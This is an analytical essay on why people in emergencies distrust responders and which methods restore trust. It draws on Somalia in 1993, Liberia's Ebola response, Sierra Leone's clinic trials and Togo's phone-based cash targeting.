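Psychology gives another reason to expect people to judge opponents too harshly. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. People said their own side fought mainly out of love for its members and the other side mainly out of hatred. Israelis who showed more of this bias were less willing to negotiate or compromise.

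Boston College's *BC psychologist points to motive attribution as prime factor* reports the researchers' explanation that people often see members of their own group care for each other but see their rivals mostly in moments of conflict. This fits many emergencies. Villagers see a burial team carry off a body but never see its members grieve for a colleague, while the team sees a crowd with stones but was not there when the same people nursed a dying man. The bias is not fixed, since Americans judged the opposing party more fairly when the researchers paid them for accuracy. However, all these participants belonged to groups with a long-running conflict, and none had to decide whether to let a nurse into the house. The bias may be weaker towards a responder people have just met.

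### Costly signals

If ordinary caution can start a spiral, a responder needs some way to show that it means well. A promise won't do much, because a hostile responder can make the same one just as easily. A costly signal is more convincing because it is an act that a well-meaning responder can accept but a hostile one would find burdensome or risky to imitate.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that trustworthy players can use such signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. His main historical case is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev's arms cuts and troop withdrawals persuaded Western governments that the Soviet Union had changed.

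A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows why the size of the risk matters. A team can walk into a village unarmed, with a 0.2 chance that someone will attack it and a 0.8 chance that it will win people's trust. A relief agency values that trust at 10, because it wants to work there for months. An impostor who only wants a quick look around values it at 2. The walk is worthwhile if:

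*0.8 × value of trust > 0.2 × loss from an attack*

The agency will go if it would lose less than 40 in an attack, and the impostor only if it would lose less than 8. When the loss is between 8 and 40, only the agency goes, so villagers who see an unarmed team can infer that it means well. Below 8 both would go, so villagers can't tell from the visit which one has come. Above 40 even the honest agency stays away.

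An impostor who wants access as badly as an aid agency does will take the same risks, so people can't tell the two apart by gestures of this kind. This happened in Abbottabad, where the CIA used real nurses and real vaccine in its search for bin Laden. They would have cost too much for a petty spy, but the expense was small to the CIA compared with the value of finding him.

*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reports strong support for the direction of the predicted effects. This is good evidence that people can understand costly signals. But a player in a laboratory risks far less than a mother deciding whether to hand over a sick child, so field evidence on trust-building is a better guide to the size of the effects in a real emergency.

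### Somalia, 1993

The UN mission in Somalia began as famine relief and within months was fighting a war in the capital. Civil war had followed the fall of the dictator Siad Barre in 1991, and by the second half of 1992 famine threatened 1.5 million people. That December an American-led force arrived to protect food deliveries, and it grew to about 37,000 troops. In May 1993 it handed over to a smaller and weaker UN force with a much larger task, disarming the factions throughout the country and helping rebuild a government.

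The faction leader Mohamed Farah Aidid, who controlled much of southern Mogadishu, had some good reasons to distrust the new mission. The UN's secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had supported Siad Barre's government when he was an Egyptian minister. In May, UN officials manoeuvred to replace Aidid as chairman of a peace conference for central Somalia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Red-Faced United Nations Keeps Lid on Somalia Report*, the UN's own commission of inquiry later concluded that this angered him and led to virulent attacks on the UN over his station, Radio Mogadishu. The commission consisted of Zambia's chief justice and two generals, from Ghana and Finland. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1994) sent the commission's report to the Security Council, but the UN was slow to publish it.

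#### The inspection

On Friday 4 June, the weekly day of rest, UN officers delivered a letter to Aidid's headquarters announcing that troops would inspect his faction's weapons stores the next morning. One of the stores was in the same compound as Radio Mogadishu. An aide to Aidid warned the officers that the inspection would mean war. The Pakistani soldiers who had to carry it out said afterwards that nobody had told them about the warning, and that they would have come better equipped if they had known.

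A weapons inspection at a radio station looks much like a takeover from the street, because in both cases soldiers surround the building, go in and break locks. Rumours of a takeover had already spread through the city, and Aidid's rivals had urged the UN to take over the station only days before. The commission found that even UN officials disagreed about whether the inspection was genuine or was cover for reconnaissance of the station, so the crowd outside had little chance of inferring its purpose correctly.

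The crowd threw stones, and a Somali man was killed in circumstances still in dispute. Gunmen then ambushed Pakistani troops on their way back from the inspections, and others attacked soldiers at a food distribution point. The commission put the Pakistani dead at 24. The United Nations' history of the mission gives 25, and President Clinton gave 23 a week after the attack. Hospitals counted between 16 and 35 dead Somalis.

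Each side blamed the day's violence on the other's malice. *The President's Radio Address* (Clinton, 1993) called it "a cold-blooded ambush on U.N. forces who were delivering food", which fairly describes what happened to the soldiers at the food point but not to those who had been inspecting weapons. Radio Mogadishu claimed a victory for the Somali people over troops who had attacked peaceful protesters, but did not mention the ambush.

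The next day, the Security Council called the attacks "calculated and premeditated" and authorised the arrest of those responsible. A year later, the commission agreed that Aidid's faction had orchestrated the attacks, but found no evidence that it had planned them before the day they happened. It also blamed the UN for political errors that had provoked them.

#### The hunt for Aidid

On 12 June UN forces struck weapons stores from the air and took Radio Mogadishu from Aidid's faction. People who had said a week earlier that the UN wanted the station now seemed to have been right, even if the inspection had not been an attempt to take it. The next day Pakistani soldiers fired a machine gun into a crowd of protesters and killed at least 14 people. On 17 June the head of the UN mission, the retired American admiral Jonathan Howe, ordered his troops to detain Aidid.

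The worst blow to the UN's standing came on 12 July, when American helicopters fired 16 missiles, without warning, into a house where leaders of Aidid's clan, the Habar Gidir, were meeting. UN commanders called the house a command centre and the meeting a council of war, but never produced evidence. Somali witnesses said the elders had gathered to discuss peace with the UN, and an American reporter in the city supported their account. Three days earlier, Howe had asked clan elders to look for a settlement. The UN put the dead at 20 at most, the Red Cross at 54 and the clan at 73. A mob then killed four foreign journalists who had come to cover the raid.

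UN leaflets and broadcasts had told the Habar Gidir that the mission wanted only Aidid and had no quarrel with the clan. These messages were weak evidence of the UN's intentions, because an enemy could easily have sent the same ones. The raid gave the clan strong evidence that the mission was hostile to it, and killed some of the people best placed to restrain Aidid.

On 3 October American special forces raided another meeting and captured 24 people, including two of Aidid's senior aides. Militiamen shot down two helicopters, and the battle that followed killed 18 American soldiers and several hundred Somalis. Clinton announced that American troops would leave by 31 March 1994, and the UN abandoned the hunt.

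Violence in Mogadishu hadn't always escalated. In February 1993 news agencies wrongly reported that the American-led force had helped one of Aidid's enemies attack the port of Kismayo. Aidid's supporters rioted in Mogadishu and wounded several marines. American commanders had intelligence that Aidid had temporarily lost control of the crowds, so they saw no point in an ultimatum that he couldn't obey. They put more guards on aid compounds and waited, and the city was calm again within two days. But it was easier for them to wait than for the UN in June, because they had far more troops, spoke to Aidid regularly, and hadn't just had two dozen soldiers killed.

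### West Point, 2014

Liberia's quarantine of West Point turned violent within hours, without any warlord's involvement. West Point is a crowded township of at least 50,000 people on a peninsula in Monrovia, the capital. In August 2014, health officials opened a holding centre for suspected Ebola patients in a school there. Residents objected that patients were coming from other parts of the city. On 16 August a crowd broke in, the patients left, and looters took mattresses and sheets that could have been infectious. Some in the crowd made the false and dangerous claim that Ebola was a hoax, but the objection to bringing in more patients was reasonable.

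Officials too had good reason to be afraid, because people who might have Ebola were now somewhere in a very dense neighbourhood. President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf ordered the whole township closed for 21 days, the longest that Ebola normally takes to show symptoms. On 20 August residents woke to find soldiers, riot police and barbed wire. Security forces then came to escort the government's local commissioner and her family out.

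When the government rescued an official from an angry crowd in West Point, many residents took it as a sign that the government meant to abandon the place. A government that cared about West Point might well have done the same, but one that planned to abandon it would be even more likely to get its own people out first. Residents threw stones and tried to break through the barricades. Soldiers opened fire, and a 15-year-old boy, Shaki Kamara, died of gunshot wounds to his legs.

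The government lifted the quarantine after ten days. Food prices had risen sharply by then, and some residents had bribed their way out, which defeated the medical purpose. In 2015 Johnson Sirleaf admitted that sending in the army had been a mistake.

Residents of West Point who said that the quarantine protected the rest of Monrovia and left them worse off were largely right, because it shut healthy people in with infected ones to make everyone outside safer. Nothing suggests that the government wanted the residents to die, but officials could have explained the quarantine perfectly and still faced this objection. Plenty of food, compensation for lost wages or a smaller closed area would have addressed it better than a clearer explanation.

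### When attackers understand the responder correctly

A responder can mean well towards a population and still threaten the power or income of particular people in it. Those people may attack because they understand the responder's purpose. The spiral model doesn't fit such attacks, because in that model the two sides would get along if each knew what the other wanted.

Somalia offers strong evidence for this explanation. Human Rights Watch (1994) reports that the American-led force ended most of the protection rackets, looting and diversion of food in the areas where it operated. This helped hungry people but took away the livelihood of gunmen who had lived off the food. The UN then planned to disarm the factions and set up elected or locally chosen district councils. Thomas Montgomery, the American general who served as the force's deputy commander, thought that rebuilding the state was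 against the warlords' interests, since each of them wanted control and Aidid was the strongest. On this view, Aidid's men correctly saw the inspectors as a threat, because the inspectors had come to count the weapons on which Aidid's power rested.

In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd argues that two well-meaning sides can fall into a spiral of conflict without either making an error in reasoning, but that most spirals probably involve at least one side with hostile aims. Kydd was writing about states. A frightened family has much less information than a foreign ministry, so honest mistakes are probably more common in emergencies than in diplomacy.

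Several kinds of evidence can help to tell a mistaken attacker from one with a conflict of interest:

| Evidence | If attackers misread the responder | If the responder threatens their power or income |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Attacks follow frightening or ambiguous acts, such as the arrival of soldiers | Attacks follow a loss, such as the end of a protection racket |
| Targets | Anyone who looks like part of the response | People whose work causes the loss, while other aid continues |
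| Demands | An explanation, a look inside, the return of a relative | Money, posts or a political concession |
| Private behaviour | They keep their own families away from the service | They use the service themselves |
| After credible reassurance | Attacks decline | Attacks continue until the interests change |

No single row is decisive. A frightened crowd may loot a clinic, and a militia leader may sincerely believe a rumour that also suits him. The last row is the most informative because it shows what people do when their beliefs about the responder change, but it is only useful if people believe the reassurance they are given and little else changes at the same time.

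Leaders and followers may also have different reasons for attacking. At Radio Mogadishu, many in the crowd seem to have feared for the station, which was popular even among people who disliked Aidid. The gunmen on the road, who had barricades and rocket-propelled grenades ready soon afterwards, look much more like a militia defending its leader's position. A militia can recruit from a frightened crowd and hide in it, so the attackers may include both people who mistook help for a threat and people who did not.

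Events after October 1993 are a partial test of Aidid's motives. His faction declared a ceasefire on 9 October, days after Clinton announced the withdrawal. The ceasefire fits both fear and conflict of interest, because the end of the hunt removed a real threat to Aidid and also gave him what he wanted. But after the UN suspended arrests in November and released most of its detainees, the faction still rejected all of the mission's political initiatives and obstructed the district councils, in some places by intimidation. If Aidid had mainly feared arrest, he should have become more cooperative. His continued opposition suggests that he objected to the plan itself, although months of war could also have left him too distrustful to believe any gesture. Conflict of interest probably explains Aidid's actions better, while fear better explains those of many people who came to support him.

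### Why reassurance can fail

Reassurance works by lowering people's estimate of the chance that a responder is hostile. In the invented village, daily unarmed visits lower that estimate from 0.61 to 0.28, and people who had refused the team now let it in. Reassurance doesn't work on a militia commander who makes his living from stolen food, because he already believes that the team has come to feed people and objects for that reason. More proof of the team's honesty confirms that he will lose money, and the lack of guards makes the team easier to attack.

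Jervis saw the same difficulty between states. He contrasted the spiral model with what he called the deterrence model, in which one side really is aggressive and sees concessions as weakness. Concessions calm a frightened opponent but encourage an aggressive one, and threats have the opposite effects. A government that mistakes one kind of opponent for the other will therefore choose a policy that makes things worse.

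An attacker whose interests conflict with a responder's may respond to a change in what he stands to gain or lose. The responder can bargain with him, protect its staff, redesign the programme so that it does less harm to his interests, or leave. When the UN commander in Mogadishu ordered Italian officers to take a position by force, they reached it by negotiating with Aidid's militia instead. The commission criticised the Italians for disobeying the commander, and one general can't run a mission if each contingent makes its own deals. Bargains also may not last. In Pakistan, Fazlullah's movement accepted polio vaccination in a peace deal with the government but later opposed vaccination again.

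A responder often won't know which kind of attacker it faces, and may face both in the same street. It can start with steps that reassure frightened people without making its staff easier to kill. Letting relatives watch the preparation of a body, for example, gives a militia no advantage. If the UN had invited neighbourhood elders to walk through the radio compound with the inspectors, that would not have helped Aidid much either. It might not have prevented the ambush, but the people outside could have learned from someone they knew whether the soldiers were counting weapons or dismantling the station.

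## What has been shown to restore trust?

During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, after its own staff had failed, Liberia's government tried something close to asking neighbourhood elders to vouch for it, which nobody had done for the soldiers at Radio Mogadishu. From June, health ministry employees had gone door to door in the capital, Monrovia, to explain the disease. Many residents didn't believe them, and some turned violent. One rumour was that the government was sending strangers to poison wells. *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings* (Tsai, Morse and Blair, 2020) reports a later survey in which 38 per cent of residents said that in July 2014 they had thought Ebola was a lie to bring in aid money.

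The government then recruited intermediaries, local people who speak or act for an outside responder in their own community. It found them through fliers in markets, radio advertisements and word of mouth. Many were already organising their neighbourhood's own response. They trained for a day or two, received a T-shirt, vest or badge, and went from house to house near their homes. They worked unpaid for most of the crisis.

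### Visited and unvisited neighbours in Monrovia

In December 2014, Tsai and colleagues surveyed adults in 78 randomly chosen communities in the city. Of the 1,188 people in the main analysis, about 40 per cent said government health workers had visited them in the past five months to talk about Ebola. The study compares visited and unvisited people in the same community, adjusting for age, sex, education, income and how they voted in 2011.

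| Outcome | Sample average | Difference if visited |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the health ministry | 27% | +9 points |
| Thinks the ministry is corrupt | 68% | −8 points |
| Thinks the ministry can provide good care | 35% | No clear difference |
| Supports contested control measures (index from 0 to 100) | 56 | +15 points |
| Attended a banned gathering in the past two weeks | 23% | −10 points |
| Broke the curfew in the past two weeks | 11% | No clear difference |

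People the canvassers visited were 26 percentage points more likely than others to support burial by government teams, the largest difference between the two groups. The canvassers seem to have improved the ministry's reputation for honesty but not for competence.

Canvassers tried to reach every household but missed some, so the visits were not randomly assigned. The comparison is fair only if the misses had nothing to do with trust. A family that hated the government might have hidden when the canvasser knocked. Some canvassers reported people hiding, though they said it was rare.

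To check whether canvassers had simply reached households that already trusted the government, Tsai and colleagues phoned 610 of the same people again in March 2015. Those who had trusted the government more in December were no more likely to have had a visit since then, which is good evidence against that explanation. Trust in the ministry also rose by about 10 points more among people who had a visit that winter than among the rest, which matches the first result, although the margin of error is wide.

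The follow-up could not retest the findings on the gatherings ban and other contested measures, because the government had lifted or phased out most of them by then. The most striking results therefore depend on the December comparison alone. The finding on gatherings also relies on self-reports, and people who have recently heard a canvasser explain the ban may be less willing to admit breaking it.

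The survey also does not show that neighbours persuade people better than officials do, because it asked about visits from "government health workers" without separating the two. The evidence that officials failed comes from interviews and reports about the early months. Many residents had not yet seen anyone die of Ebola, so officials had a harder case to make than the canvassers did by autumn.

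Some trust also returned without any canvassing. Between December and March, an index of general trust in government rose by 7 points among people who had no visit, and by a further 5 among those who did. The fading of the epidemic may have helped. Arthur, Horng and colleagues (2022), in *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic*, asked 1,433 people in three other Liberian communities to recall how their trust had changed. In the town with the most Ebola, trust fell significantly between the start of the epidemic and its peak. People who knew someone with the disease also reported less trust. The respondents were recalling events from more than three years earlier, but the pattern makes sense, since people trust a government less when it can't stop the deaths, whatever its canvassers do.

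The MIT News headline *How door-to-door canvassing slowed an epidemic* overstates what Tsai and colleagues found. They measured attitudes and reported behaviour, not infections, and cases in Liberia were already falling by September 2014.

### Why people believed the canvassers

Familiarity with the canvassers can't be the whole explanation, because only 30 per cent of the people who reported a visit had known them beforehand. Monrovia's communities typically have 3,000 to 5,000 residents, many of whom moved there during the civil war, and some residents threw stones at the local volunteers too.

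Tsai and colleagues offer another explanation, based on about 80 interviews in 40 communities. They call it source accountability, the ability of listeners to watch and punish the person who gives them information. Listeners know that a canvasser who will suffer for lying has a good reason to tell the truth.

Seeing how the canvassers lived mattered because people suspected them of taking money to help the government spread Ebola. One canvasser asked, if he were selling his neighbours, "would I still be wearing slippers?" Another said that people trusted him only after they saw that his life hadn't improved and that he owned a single bucket. Residents had no way to check whether a ministry employee from across the city was just as poor.

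Canvassers also made it easy for residents to find and punish them if they lied. Some walked residents to the canvassers' own front doors. One wrote his phone number on walls all over the community. In West Point, volunteers stressed their connection with More than Me, a local school and charity, partly because its building gave angry residents somewhere to go. These gestures were credible because someone who planned to lie would be unlikely to reveal where he lived. Tsai told MIT News that the canvassers were "like guarantors for a loan" to the government.

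Official badges sometimes helped too. Frightened households, even those that knew the canvassers, would not listen until they saw some identification. But when the West Point volunteers first put on health ministry vests in October, residents tried to throw water on them and accused them of bringing Ebola. The volunteers then wore the charity's T-shirt three days a week and the ministry's vest the other four, so that residents could see the same people doing the same work in both.

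The interviews make it plausible that source accountability helped, but they don't measure its effect. The interviewees were mostly canvassers explaining their own success, and the researchers deliberately oversampled communities with a lot of canvassing. Nobody tested whether canvassers who gave out their addresses persuaded more people than those who didn't.

Accountability also covers only what the intermediary knows. It would not have exposed the CIA's vaccination drive in Abbottabad, because the nurses didn't know its purpose. Liberia's canvassers couldn't inspect the ministry's accounts, so they were risking their own standing to vouch for a government they mostly had to take on trust.

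### Clinics that had to answer to patients

Liberia had to win people's trust in the middle of an epidemic. In neighbouring Sierra Leone, researchers had by chance begun testing ways to improve ordinary clinics about two years before Ebola arrived (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2020, *Building Resilient Health Systems*). Working with the government and three aid organisations, they sorted 254 government clinics into groups of similar ones, mostly threes. Within each group, they randomly assigned clinics to receive community monitoring, enter a competition for staff awards, or carry on as before.

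Community monitoring began with a meeting where facilitators showed clinic staff a scorecard and listened to their frustrations. The scorecard compared local health measures, such as child deaths and vaccination rates, with the district average. The facilitators then met residents without the staff present. Residents often complained that nurses were rude or didn't take time to listen, while nurses complained that sick people stayed away. Next the two groups met, usually for three or four hours, and signed an agreement that named a person responsible for each promise. The facilitators came back after one, three and nine months to check who had kept their promises.

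The awards were much simpler. The best clinic and the most improved clinic in each district would win a letter of commendation and a plaque or wall clock. The researchers kept the scoring formula secret so that staff wouldn't neglect whatever it left out.

Before Ebola came, both programmes modestly increased people's use of clinics and their satisfaction with health care, though neither supplied medicine, equipment or extra nurses. Deaths of children under five also fell by 38 per cent where clinics had community monitoring.

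Christensen and colleagues studied the epidemic using government records from 160 sections, small administrative areas that each contained one clinic from the trial. They counted every suspected patient recorded between September 2014 and April 2015, including those who later tested negative.

| | No programme | Community monitoring | Staff awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections | 54 | 46 | 60 |
| Reported cases | 515 | 735 | 795 |
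| Reported cases per section | 9.5 | 16.0 | 13.3 |

After statistical adjustment, the two programmes together increased reported cases by 62 per cent. The evidence is stronger for community monitoring, because the increase under staff awards alone could be due to chance. According to J-PAL's *Building Resilient Health Systems*, about one in four reported patients died in sections without a programme, compared with about one in ten under community monitoring. The staff awards had no clear effect on deaths.

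Those death rates cover only patients in the records, because Sierra Leone has no complete register of deaths. A clinic that attracts many people with harmless fevers will have a lower death rate even if its care is no better. But the sections with a programme also had more patients with confirmed Ebola, which should have raised their death rate.

#### Could something else explain the extra cases?

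The programmes are unlikely to have increased reported cases by spreading the virus, because almost none of the confirmed patients can have caught Ebola at the clinic after reporting. Ebola takes at least two days to cause symptoms, and in 99 per cent of confirmed cases the patient had symptoms or a laboratory test within two days of coming forward.

The effect doesn't seem to have come from officials searching harder in places where aid organisations had been active. Investigators traced the contacts of 59 per cent of confirmed patients in sections without a programme, but only 22 per cent under community monitoring and 28 per cent under staff awards. Laboratory testing and the number of case workers didn't differ significantly. Patients don't seem to have travelled in from neighbouring sections either, since the effect was no larger next to sections without a programme.

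The researchers are less convincing when they argue that the programme areas did not happen to have more Ebola. They say that the share of reported cases that proved to be Ebola was about the same everywhere. But by their own totals, laboratories confirmed 248 of 1,530 reported cases (16 per cent) in sections with a programme and 21 of 515 (4 per cent) in sections without one. Their comparison averages the share across every section in every week. About four fifths of those weekly entries had no reported cases, so most of the values in the average are assumptions.

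Ebola spreads in clusters, so a few chains of infection could by chance have added many confirmed cases. Excluding confirmed cases, programme sections still had about 12 reports each, roughly a third more than the 9 or so in other sections. Some of those reports might also have come from people frightened by a nearby outbreak. The programmes probably made people more willing to come forward, but the true effect may well be smaller than 62 per cent.

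#### Trust that clinics had earned

The published version, Christensen, Dube and colleagues (2021), attributes the effect to patients' better opinion of the care, and partly to better care. If the meetings had only made nurses seem kinder, the programme would have drawn sick people into clinics that were no safer than before. But the fall in child deaths suggests that the clinics under community monitoring deserved some of the extra trust.

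The programmes were also cheap, at $6,375 per clinic. During the epidemic the authorities set up emergency care centres at an average of $707,274 each. The centres drew in about three times as many extra patients per section, but each extra patient tested cost $38,232, compared with $1,084 for the programmes. Christensen and colleagues calculate that the programmes are better value if the chance of such an epidemic is more than 2 or 3 per cent, not counting the children they may have saved in normal times.

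Other countries may not get the same results. In Uganda, the original community monitoring programme reduced child deaths by a third in the mid-2000s, but another a decade later had weak effects. Far fewer Ugandan children were dying by then, so clinics had less room to improve. Nobody has yet repeated the Ebola result in another epidemic.

### Does acting on feedback reduce refusals?

Many agencies now collect complaints and rumours during an emergency so they can adjust what they do. During the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, more than 800 Red Cross volunteers recorded comments, and analysts turned these into more than 80 quick reports for the response's leaders, according to Earle-Richardson and colleagues.

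Collecting comments changes nothing until someone acts on them. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's *Research snapshot* reports that decision-makers struggled to understand the comments and adapt the response to them. The underlying study, *The response is like a big ship*, examined how leaders used the comments, not whether residents then refused less often.

The closest evidence to a measured effect comes from changes to burials. *One Health preparedness for Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, a paper on lessons from the 2026 outbreak, attributes the windowed body bags and families' larger role at burials to community comments. IASC's *The Grand Bargain in Practice* reports that negative comments about burials then fell significantly and that communities reported more deaths to the burial teams. The increase in reported deaths is better evidence of trust, because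 a family that calls the team knows it will lose control of the body. But the report gives no comparison area, and calls also increase when more people die.

*Performance of a safe and dignified burial intervention during an Ebola epidemic*, a study of the same outbreak, found that families or communities seldom refused a burial team outright, but refusal was a serious obstacle when it happened. Teams of local people who stayed in their own communities apparently did well. They also ran a greater risk of infecting themselves or the bereaved family, so gaining trust made burials somewhat less safe. According to the study, better access to news may not improve how people feel about a response.

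IFRC's *World Disasters Report 2026* has newer examples, but they are mostly accounts by the organisations that did the work. In Yemen, the Red Crescent puts up banners at aid distributions listing who qualifies and what each person gets, with a complaints booth beside them. This is a sensible response to rumours of favouritism, and anyone in the queue can check the lists. According to the Yemeni account, this has changed how communities see the organisation, but the account gives no figures.

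Kyrgyzstan's Red Crescent reports that its volunteers reached more than 2,000 families with unvaccinated children in 2023 and 2024. New vaccine refusals across the country fell only from 20,486 to 19,760, or less than 4 per cent. Refusals might have risen without the visits, but the national totals cannot show this. The organisation also found that some health workers were turning families away, a problem volunteers could not fix by listening.

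None of these sources compares places where responders acted on feedback with similar places where they didn't, so it is still unclear whether feedback systems reduce refusals. There is even less evidence on whether they reduce attacks.

### Which methods have the best evidence?

This ranking goes by the strength of the evidence that a method worked during an emergency, not by how large its effect might be.

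| | Method | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Community monitoring of clinics before a crisis | Randomised trial in Sierra Leone | One epidemic, and the size of the effect is uncertain |
| 2 | Local intermediaries whom residents can find and punish | Visited and unvisited people in Monrovia, with a follow-up | Visits weren't random, and the reason for success is unproven |
| 3 | Awards for clinic staff | The same trial in Sierra Leone | The effect on Ebola reports could be chance |
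| 4 | Changing the practice that people object to | Fewer complaints and more reported deaths after burials changed in Congo | No comparison area |
| 5 | Testimony from past recipients and local leaders | GiveDirectly's refusals fell sharply in part of one Kenyan subcounty | Refusals barely moved in another |
| 6 | Collecting feedback, whether or not anyone acts on it | Agencies' own accounts | No measured effect on refusals |

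Messages from unfamiliar officials don't make the list, because the best-documented attempt is the one that Liberia abandoned.

The top-ranked method requires months of meetings beforehand, so an agency that arrives in the second week of an outbreak can't use it. Local canvassers need only a day or two of training. Changing the offending practice may deserve to rank higher than fourth, because it removes the grievance itself. The evidence for it is thin, partly because a trial would mean denying some families a gentler burial, but an agency shouldn't wait for a trial before letting relatives see the dead person's face.

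Neither the Monrovia survey nor the Sierra Leone trial measured violence. More people supported burial teams in the survey, and more people came to clinics in the trial. It is reasonable to hope that such communities also throw fewer stones at responders, though greater trust would not stop militias that attack for money or power.

### Winning consent for a bad programme

Methods that build trust in a good programme could also help a government win support for a harmful one. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that persuading citizens isn't always good for them, and their results give some support to this concern. People who had a visit about Ebola were 9 percentage points more likely to say they would do what the government told them even if they disagreed, and 11 points more likely to support cremating people who died with Ebola-like symptoms. Many Liberians thought cremation would deny the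 dead a peaceful afterlife, and the government phased it out in late 2014.

People the canvassers visited were also more likely to support the ban on gatherings, which some Liberians suspected was protecting the ruling party in that December's Senate election. Most canvassers told their supervisors about suspected cases, so a neighbour who vouched for the government might also report a family to it. This was probably justified in a deadly epidemic, and much of the extra compliance may have saved lives. But canvassers could have raised support for a cruel or useless measure in much the same way.

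Community monitoring is harder to abuse because it gave residents some power over the clinic itself. They could complain about a nurse, get a promise in writing and ask three months later what the clinic had done about it. In Monrovia, residents could punish the canvasser but not the ministry. The organisers of the monitoring chose what went on the scorecard, and residents couldn't dismiss anyone, but staff at a clinic that stayed bad would still have had to explain why to residents.

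Responders give people more reason to trust them when they accept limits on what they can do, such as by letting families choose a burial place or posting rules where people can hold staff to them. A responder that only hires better-liked messengers hasn't accepted any such limit, so people have less reason to change their minds about it.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that local intermediaries might also help with policing and counter-insurgency, but those uses are much riskier. Nearly everyone in Monrovia wanted Ebola gone, whatever they thought of the government. Villagers whom an army wants to recruit against insurgents may not share its aims, and some will have good reasons to refuse.

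## How have people in emergencies received AI systems so far?

Residents of Monrovia could complain at the home of the canvasser who had vouched for the government. Someone who gets cash or a flood warning from an AI system may never meet anyone responsible for it. That could make people more suspicious, but it also removes some common causes of suspicion, such as an armed escort or an official who helps relatives first.

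Researchers have seldom asked people affected by emergencies what they think of AI systems. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies of people and AI in disasters. Most of the systems in those studies are tools for responders, such as software that sorts social media posts or assigns tasks to rescue robots. Studies of such tools can show that they help dispatchers, but not what survivors think of them. The best evidence from people whom AI systems were meant to help comes from a cash programme in Togo and flood alerts in the Indian state of Bihar.

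### Cash by algorithm in Togo

Togo's government launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, when COVID-19 lockdowns stopped many people from working. Applicants dialled a code on a basic mobile phone and entered their voter identity number. Those who qualified got the money on their phones at once, without visiting an office. At first the programme used no machine learning and paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé, according to the jobs listed on the voter roll. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports 4.4 million attempts to register on the first day, in a country of about 8 million people. Many must have been repeat attempts, but suspicion can't have kept everyone away.

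Later that year the government wanted to reach the rural poor. It worked with GiveDirectly, the charity whose money many households in Homa Bay had refused. Togo had no list of who was poor and no time to make one during a pandemic, so Aiken and colleagues developed a way to choose recipients in two steps:

1. Machine learning estimated the wealth of each small area of the country from satellite images. The government used these estimates to pick the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, or districts.
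2. A second model learned from a phone survey of 8,915 people how poorer people's phone use differs from that of richer people. It then gave each subscriber a poverty score, based on records of how they used their phones but not on what they said in calls or texts.

The budget covered about 29 per cent of people in those districts. Applicants with scores below the cut-off were paid, and the others got a text message saying they weren't eligible at this time. This phase paid 138,585 people, according to *GiveDirectly and Center for Effective Global Action*, an account by one of the project's funders. Debenedetti (2021), in *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer*, counts 819,972 recipients across all phases, so roughly one in six were selected using machine learning.

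Only about 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register for the rural phase of Novissi in Togo. Of those who tried, 72 per cent succeeded, and registration took four attempts on average. Aiken and colleagues attribute the missing 60 per cent to a lack of awareness, but they calculated that figure by comparing attempts with the number of registered voters. This comparison can't distinguish people who never heard of Novissi from any who heard of it and thought it was a trick. In Homa Bay, the charity could count refusals because field staff had made the offer in person.

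#### Who was left out

Aiken and colleagues compared the phone-based method with other ways of choosing recipients in the same rural districts. The table shows how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method would have missed.

| Way of choosing recipients | Share of the poorest missed |
|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
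| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% |
| People who spend least on their phones | 68% |
| A lottery | 70% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% |

The phone-based method did better than these alternatives, but it still missed more than half of the poorest 29 per cent, and just under half of the people it selected belonged to that group. Poverty in this comparison was itself estimated from survey answers, so some of the apparent errors may not be real. Even so, a villager who was refused by text while a better-off neighbour was paid could easily be right that the result was unfair.

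Nothing suggests that anyone rigged the scores, and the model did not wrongly exclude women or particular ethnic groups much more often than others. But applicants also needed access to a phone, and a 2018–2019 survey found that only 33 per cent of rural women owned one, compared with 71 per cent of rural men. People could share a phone if each had their own SIM card, which reduced the problem but made some women depend on a husband or neighbour.

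The scores also go out of date. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as the method had improved on choosing by area. An agency that reused old scores in the next emergency would give people more reason to complain.

GiveDirectly's *Innovations in Togo and the future of cash distribution* (2021) proposes using the algorithm as a fast first step, then sending ground teams to enrol people it missed. The teams would also give rejected applicants someone to question, though the method would lose some of the speed and low cost that made it attractive.

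#### What villagers worried about

In early 2023, Kahn, Pere and colleagues interviewed 32 people in three rural Togolese villages about privacy for *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024). Fifteen had received Novissi money, 13 had registered but received nothing, and four had never registered.

Most of their worries were about people close to them. Poor families felt ashamed if neighbours learned they had no food, and people who were doing well feared jealousy and witchcraft. Husbands and wives worried that the other would take their money. Abide, a 38-year-old woman, had once hidden from almost everyone that her family had gone three days without food. She would not mind the government knowing, because "they are not here so they won't talk about you". Of the 15 people the researchers asked about phone records, 11 worried mainly that someone nearby might see the records.

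Residents of Monrovia found distant officials less credible because they couldn't watch or punish them, whereas these Togolese villagers saw distance as protection. The difference probably comes from what people feared. Someone who thinks the government may poison the well wants its messenger close enough to hold accountable, but someone who fears gossip would rather tell a stranger or a machine than a neighbour. An AI system that asks about hunger or debt may therefore get franker answers than a local volunteer, at least where people don't fear whoever runs it.

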